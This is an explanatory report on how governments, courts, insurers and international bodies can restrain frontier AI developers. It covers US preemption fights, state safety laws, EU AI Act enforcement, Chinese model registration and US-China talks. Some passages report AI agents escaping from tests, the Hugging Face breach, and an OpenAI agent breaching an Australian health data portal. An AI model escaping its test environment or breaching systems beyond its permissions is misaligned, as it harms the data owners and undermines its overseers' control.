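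- **March 2026:** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **June 2026:** Trahan and Obernolte proposed a three-year override in a draft bill. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed it.
- **July 2026:** The FRONTIER Act replaced that draft with a narrower override, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement against some state laws.
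- **November 2026:** Trahan proposed to override only those state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

None of these attempts had become law by early December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC argues a president cannot abolish state laws by order. A president can order federal lawyers to sue, but the courts decide whether they win.

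The federal government can still influence state law without winning in court. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but stalled in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The timing suggests that the letter mattered, though senators might have had their own objections. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

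Colorado is a less certain case. It replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. But Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the 2024 law when he signed it, so the state might have weakened it even without the suits.

Industry's main argument for a federal override is that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimated that an override would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it from taxes on the growth it expects from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, also argued at a debate on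 1 December that differing rules hurt small businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

That argument is reasonable for rules on chatbots or hiring software, which affect thousands of firms. It is much weaker for frontier safety laws, which place their main duties on a few companies with revenue above $500 million that can afford to comply with several similar laws. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but at the same debate he objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

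Trahan's new approach, called floor preemption, would let stronger state laws stand, but someone would have to decide which laws are stronger. If a federal law required companies to report incidents within five days, it would override California's general 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour deadline. The comparison would be harder if one state required audits and another required faster reports.

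### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act resemble each other closely, because New York rewrote its law to match California's.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
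| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 30 times what DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3. It covers the largest models for now. But if the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, developers could within a year train a model that falls below the threshold and is as capable as one just above it today.

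SB 53 is stronger than its modest list of duties suggests because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a developer commits in its framework to certain safeguards before releasing a model, releasing the model without them can break state law, and California's attorney general can then seek a penalty. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, a stage that many other rules do not cover.

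However, a company can lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also small. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million (about $1.4 million a day), California's largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue, and New York's is about two days' revenue. The fine alone would not deter a developer that expected to gain a month's lead by breaking the rules, though the publicity might.

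Neither law bans the release of a dangerous model. California's legislature passed such a ban in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature included one in the original RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it removed as a condition of signing.

Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not. The value of these audits depends on the auditors. Crowell & Moring report that California laws signed in autumn 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors.

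The two Californian bills on this subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, began with different designs. In its 2025 version, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Neither version had a computing threshold like SB 53's or required frontier developers to hire an auditor. These designs complement a law like Illinois's, because a duty to commission an audit achieves little if anyone can call themselves an auditor.

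States may do more in 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in five, including Texas and Ohio. Attorneys general can investigate companies under existing consumer law without waiting for new AI legislation.

### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Lobbying is an attempt to influence officials. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly succeeds in turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Proving capture requires some idea of what the rules would have been without the industry's efforts.

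Lobbying on AI is easy to count because American lobbyists must file quarterly reports. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, found 458 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024, an increase of 41%. These counts include any organisation whose filings mention AI, such as a university seeking research money. They don't show how much each one spent on AI or what it obtained.

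Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) studied regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by asking 17 AI policy experts how companies influence policy. Among the channels the experts described, agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The study uses Hunter's reputational method and has the same weakness. The opinions of 17 experts can identify plausible channels of influence, but they can't establish that any channel changed a rule.

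The influences on the June order are better documented. The White House had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony. It cancelled the signing after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China. When he signed the order 12 days later, the longest review period had fallen from 90 days to 30.

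The pressure probably shortened the review, given the timing. The May draft had already ruled out mandatory licensing, so the pressure did not make the review voluntary. Trump's stated reason is consistent with this account, since the callers may have persuaded him with that argument.

Capture can also produce more regulation. Some critics of the Accord fear this, because they say compliance costs favour the largest developers. The state laws limit this danger by giving companies with less than $500 million in revenue fewer duties, but they do less to stop the largest companies from shaping the rules that apply only to them.

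### Campaign money and voters

AI executives and investors funded opposing political groups in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns), favours light federal regulation. Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and received $1 million from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit related to Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

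The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found the same pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sledge compared spending records with independent race ratings and found that, by late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested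 general-election races.

The groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June despite this advantage. The race is better evidence that heavy spending can fail than that the industry can punish a regulator, which many people took it to prove.

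The winning side also lost a planned donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees objected to the group's role in the race. This is a clearer case of employee influence than the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, because the employees changed a specific decision.

Leading the Future also lost in South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent $4 million to $5 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points. Some of the winning candidates it backed may not act as it hopes, either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

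Donors may be buying access rather than votes. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings, and randomly varied whether the request revealed that the visitors were donors. Visitors identified as donors met senior officials three to four times as often. Access is especially useful to people who want to stop a bill, because they need to persuade only one chamber, a committee or the president, while supporters have to win at every stage.

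Voters may now matter more than donors. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. Voters in 43 cities also chose to restrict data centres. These results give politicians good reason to fear looking too close to the industry, but less reason to support delaying the release of frontier models. The question about choice of candidate combined AI with data centres, and someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise may have no opinion about how long OpenAI should test its next model.

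## What can other governments and international bodies decide?

Most frontier developers are American, but they sell their models almost everywhere, so a foreign government can set conditions for selling them in its own market. It usually cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas or using it internally there. China is the main exception, because it has its own frontier developers and makes them register a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. Governments could also act together to restrain developers, but no international agreement yet requires any company to delay a model.

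### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide them. These companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

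A developer does not need the Office's approval before a release. The Office has four main powers over a model that falls short.

| Power | What the Office can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Several rounds since late August |
| Evaluate | Demand access to the model and test it | None |
| Order measures | Require safeguards, restrict sales, or have the model withdrawn | None |
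| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

For a company with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. In New York, the fine for one violation would be at most about two days' revenue. An order to withdraw a model would usually cost the developer more than a fine, because it would lose its European sales of that model for as long as the order lasted.

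Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests that the Commission made in late August. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure the models, monitor them after release and use outside evaluators. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data had to provide them and show how they comply with copyright law.

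The Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the AI agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

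The companies have a plausible defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test. But as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) points out, Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce their risks, including those from development. Commission guidelines from July 2025 also treat later versions built on the same large training run as one model, so duties attached to a released version might cover an unreleased successor. If the Commission wins this argument, it will have some authority over internal deployment, which most regulators lack.

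A decision could take years. In December 2023, the Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and it fined the company €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have replaced the models in question several times.

Donald Trump's complaint that the EU targets American technology companies gives the Commission another reason to hesitate, but it still placed ChatGPT under the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act in August, after the service passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply and could face fines of up to 6% of global revenue. These rules cover issues such as illegal content and the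 protection of minors, so they are unlikely to delay a frontier model.

### Products that European rules delayed or changed

Data protection law, which is older than the AI Act, has produced the best-documented delays.

| Product | What the authority did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | Blocked Italian users for four weeks, then added age checks and a form for objecting to training |
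| Google Bard, 2023 | Ireland's regulator said Google had not given it enough information | Postponed the EU launch by about a month |
| Meta AI, 2024 | Ireland's regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts | Postponed the EU launch until March 2025 |

In each case, the company changed its plans within days of the regulator's intervention, so the intervention probably caused the change. But the delays applied only to Europe and did not stop the company from developing its model elsewhere.

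EU rules can also change products outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that a company will follow EU rules worldwide if that is cheaper than maintaining separate versions. A developer can easily switch off a feature in one region, but training a frontier model twice would be very expensive. EU rules on training and testing are therefore more likely to have worldwide effects than rules on features. A company can instead keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did when it excluded European companies from its licence for the Llama 4 models.

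It can be hard to credit one regulator with a change in a company's behaviour, as the case of xAI's chatbot Grok shows. In January 2026, people on X were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Within days, X announced that it would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people with Grok to put them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January, after that announcement, so the investigation cannot have caused the change. But the Commission had already ordered X to preserve documents about Grok, which may have added to the pressure. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

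### British access without a law

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but two years later the Labour government had not introduced a bill. UK AISI, part of the technology ministry, can therefore test unreleased models only if the developers agree.

A developer that agrees to testing gives the institute an unreleased version of its model, sometimes with safeguards removed so that staff can measure what the model can do. The staff test it and share their findings with the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. The institute may publish some of the results, but it cannot order the developer to delay the release.

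At the summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several leading developers agreed in principle to government testing. In return, they benefit from the expertise of the UK's testing institute, which employs former researchers from leading developers and works with the security services, which know about threats that companies cannot study alone. A good result can also reassure customers, and cooperation weakens the case for legislation.

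By May 2026, UK AISI, which relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, had already tested Anthropic's Mythos model, while the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because its AI Office could not yet enforce the AI Act. The office can now demand access and fine a developer that refuses. If a developer stopped cooperating with UK AISI after a damaging result, the institute could do little except tell ministers or the public.

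### How China approves a model

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public AI services. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission headed by Xi Jinping, so it has both state and party authority. The industry ministry (MIIT) oversees technology companies, the planning agency (NDRC) influences where data centres go, the commerce ministry controls technology exports, and the police enforce cybersecurity rules.

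Rules from August 2023 require companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. In practice, this means that a company

1. tests the model against a national standard that lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values";

2. submits the results and documents on its training data to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests;

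3. waits for the national CAC to accept the registration.

The standard requires at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything.

Registration can delay a release by months. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services. The process therefore lets the CAC block public releases in practice, but it concentrates on the content of a model's output rather than, for example, the model's ability to break into computers. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company uses only internally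 or does not offer to the public in mainland China.

China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to a machine, and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Before the rules took effect, and so before the CAC could enforce them, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies, would disable their human-like custom agents.

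Chinese leaders could probably stop more than the written rules suggest. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. China's leaders could almost certainly hold back a model too. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. Such limits could stop Chinese companies from publishing their best weights and give American developers more time before comparable capabilities become available to everyone. But China might adopt them to keep an advantage, so they would not show that it was willing to slow down.

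### What Australia can obtain

Australia has no frontier developer, but its government has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its health data portals. The Australian parliament's inquiry into OpenAI has the ordinary powers of a parliamentary committee, which can summon witnesses and documents within Australia, question people in public and recommend laws. A company that refuses a summons can be held in contempt of parliament and fined up to A$25,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The committee also has little legal power over executives and records in California.

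A committee can still get a company to disclose facts it has not volunteered. In September 2024, a Meta executive admitted to an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had trained AI on Australian adults' public posts going back to 2007. She also confirmed that Australians could not opt out as Europeans could. The inquiry could not give Australians that choice, which would have required a law.

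Australia can change products when it passes a law. Its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 started in December 2025, and within about a month platforms had removed or restricted roughly 4.7 million accounts. But companies can bargain over a law's terms. In 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week over a bill that would have made it pay publishers, and the government amended the bill. A country of Australia's size can probably obtain testimony and local product changes, but without allies it has little chance of delaying a model's release elsewhere.

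### The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks stalled. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while China treated the talks more as a way to stabilise the relationship. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in May 2026. The two governments put AI into their trade negotiations, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead.

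Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts a September meeting as the first round of the US-China AI dialogue. At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round was due in November, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, said both sides had confirmed the date as 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an outcome, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

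Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting an agreement on guardrails. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough, which fits the published statements better.

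Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government must make its own companies report serious incidents before the incident channel can work. The two sides then have to assign technical staff and agree on which incidents justify an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not name the staff or explain what would happen after an alert.

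Reporting deadlines could slow warnings between the United States and China. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, and California normally allows 15 days. If an American warning depended on California's deadline, it could reach Beijing two weeks after an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers.

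Chinese and American experts have discussed definitions that official talks would need to settle. In November 2025, more than 30 participants from the two countries met in Dubai to discuss levels of AI risk and the meaning of "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, put shared risk levels and rules for reporting incidents at the top of the November agenda, and proposed consequences for failing to report. Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, told the account that California could act first if Washington moved slowly.

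*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent announced a plan in a speech on 10 November to exchange methods for testing models before release. This is more relevant than accident alerts, which would not tell either country whether the other's developers were holding back a model. If both countries used the same tests, they could at least agree on when a model was dangerous enough to delay. They would still need to see each other's results to solve an assurance game, and neither has offered to share them. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

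Some specialists would rather keep the talks modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a technical exchange on dangers both countries face, without negotiations over a treaty or export controls. Such an exchange is more likely to survive a dispute over chips. That risk is real because the Treasury, which leads the American side of the dialogue, also helped draft the chip rule that the Commerce Department released three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But a technical exchange alone would leave both countries free to race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

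### The United Nations, the summits and the testing network

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and others. Its first sessions are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding decisions, and both are limited to non-military AI.

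The United States voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them 117 to 2. China, by contrast, wants the UN to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted them to publish, though it did not lead them to delay any AI systems. Companies have since weakened some of their commitments. The United States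 and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration, and the New Delhi summit of 2026 gave more attention to access to AI and its economic benefits.

Government testing bodies formed an international network in November 2024. Its founding members included the American and British institutes, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Australia, but not China. Members have run joint tests to find out why two laboratories can get different results from the same model. Common testing methods would help any agreement that limits capabilities, because a developer could otherwise look for the laboratory with the most lenient test. But the network cannot make a company submit a model or wait for the results.

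### Designs for an international institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) compares several possible institutions, including a scientific commission, a body that sets and monitors standards, and a joint safety laboratory. Others have proposed a club of states. The designs differ in what they would need to coordinate a delay.

| Design | What it would do | What it would need |
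|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Establish which risks experts agree on | Timely access to unreleased models |
| Inspectorate | Check that developers keep to agreed limits | A limit, and access to data centres |
| Joint laboratory | Develop or study advanced AI for several states | Chips, staff and a way to restrain outsiders |
| Club | Reserve benefits for states that follow its rules | Benefits worth more than the cost of the rules |

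A scientific panel is the easiest international body to create, since states give up nothing by joining. But it may be too slow, because a report that takes a year to write could describe models that developers have already replaced.

An inspectorate would do the most to make a breach detectable. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would regularly save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check whether the records matched the training the developer had declared. If a secret training run used 10% of the registered chips, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it used 1%, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips for a similar chance. The calculation assumes that nobody can falsify the records and that the register of chips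 is complete, since inspectors could not sample smuggled chips.

A joint laboratory could end the race among its members by replacing their separate projects with one, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever ran it. A laboratory that did only safety research would depend on developers for access to their best models, and Ho and colleagues worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

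Countries could form a club that restricts AI trade with countries that don't meet its regulatory standard. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries whose regulation meets a minimum standard. Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or to sell them AI chips. Suppose following the rules costs a country 5 units of income, and exclusion costs it 1 unit for each member it can no longer trade with. The country would stay out of a club of four but join a club of six, so the club needs many founders or economically large ones.

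The US government already uses smaller groups of countries for economic purposes, and in November it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, reports that China's foreign ministry criticised closed and exclusive circles when asked about the agreement. China would be the hardest country to pressure by exclusion, because it has its own developers and increasingly its own chips. A group that excluded China could coordinate American and European companies but would not settle their main worry about falling behind.

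### Several bodies or one

States are more likely to end up with several overlapping AI bodies than with a single agency, although a single agency would be simpler. Klein and Patrick (2024) make this case in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*. A regime complex is a set of institutions that deal with the same subject, with none in charge. Governments want different things from AI governance, including safety, trade, military restraint and access for poorer countries, and each aim suits a different group of members. The disagreement between the United States and China over the UN makes a single agency even less likely.

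Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Fragmentation and the Future*, warned that when institutions overlap, states and companies can choose whichever forum suits them best. For example, a developer that disliked one body's standard could claim to follow another's. But they also argued that a central institution may be slow and hard to reform, and that a badly designed one could be worse than none.

Several bodies can also detect more problems than a single body can, provided they have separate sources of information. If three bodies each have an independent 40% chance of detecting a breach, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three rely on the same report from the developer, the chance is still 40%.

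## What can courts, liability, insurers and competition law change?

Once somebody sues, a judge can forbid a model's release with an injunction, and the prospect of paying damages can make releasing it less attractive. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents and give testimony, and a settlement can include changes to a product. Most American suits against AI developers so far have concerned copyright, trademarks or harm to individual users rather than catastrophic risk.

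### What lawsuits have changed so far

Courts can issue injunctions quickly. Cameo, which sells personalised videos from celebrities, sued OpenAI on 28 October 2025 for using its name for a feature of the video app Sora. Twenty-four days later, a federal judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name, and OpenAI renamed the feature "Characters". To get such an order, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. A trademark owner can point to confused customers, but someone who fears that a model will help criminals has much less evidence before a crime happens.

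The threat of damages led to the largest copyright settlement, which gave AI developers a good reason to buy or license books but no reason to delay a model. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and in June 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, so roughly 480,000 books could have cost Anthropic $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw or retrain its Claude models, and the payment equals about 1% of the cash and short-term investments it held a year later.

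Some copyright suits fail. Programmers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from public collections on GitHub. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because the programmers had not made clear that they wanted to pursue a claim about AI inputs.

Settlement terms can change a product more than a payment does. Universal Music sued Udio for training its song-generating model on Universal's recordings. When they settled in October 2025, Udio immediately stopped users from downloading the songs they had made and began planning a licensed service. A month later, Suno, a similar company, settled with Warner Music and agreed to retire its existing models once it launched licensed ones in 2026. Udio and Suno were small companies that needed the music industry's catalogues, while Anthropic could afford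 to pay and carry on.

Elon Musk asked a court for $150 billion in damages from OpenAI, the removal of Sam Altman and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes a different appeal, in a trade secrets case brought by his company xAI.

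Musk's trial produced useful evidence about who can delay a model. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice. He said its requests for more data had also held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. Kolter was describing his own committee, though he was under oath. The public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or for how long.

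### Harm to chatbot users

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the following month. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model Raine had used, from ChatGPT. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day by then, so the company might have retired it without the lawsuit.

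State governments then took legal action too. Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, reports that in June 2026, 42 attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena about matters including its treatment of minors, and Florida became the first state to sue it. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, the states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

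Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, made a bigger change in November 2025, when it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. Megan Garcia had sued it in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a judge let most of her case go ahead, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. Senators had also proposed banning such chatbots for minors, so lawsuits were not the only pressure on the company. It agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026. By October it was in bankruptcy, and WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that more than 20 states wanted safeguards for users' private conversations in any sale of its assets.

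These suits changed features and age limits within months. Damages would delay a frontier model only if they were large enough to outweigh the profit from releasing it early. Suppose waiting a month would cost a developer $500 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. Waiting would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, twice what it costs. But a developer worth $40 billion cannot pay more than that. If courts would find it liable only half the time, waiting reduces its expected damages by just 0.01 × 0.5 × $40 billion, or $200 million, so it does better by releasing the model immediately.

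A new EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will make it easier to hold AI developers liable. It treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive does not help them if the maker cannot pay.

### What insurers can do

Insurance could reduce that problem, because an insurer has its own money at stake. It can charge more for a risky model, require tests before it sells cover, or refuse to insure some kinds of harm. If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion disaster in the example, cutting its probability by one percentage point would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $1 billion, so it could offer the developer a large discount for waiting.

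Actual cover is much smaller. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. On a policy of that size, cutting the chance of a disaster by one percentage point saves the insurer an average of $3 million, far too little to make a frontier developer wait a month. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

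Insurers have also tried to avoid AI risks altogether. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude these risks from some policies, and since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general business cover. These exclusions may affect a developer's customers more than the developer. For example, a hospital that loses its cover for mistakes by an AI agent might postpone using one, or ask the developer to pay for any harm. That would slow external deployment without affecting training or internal use.

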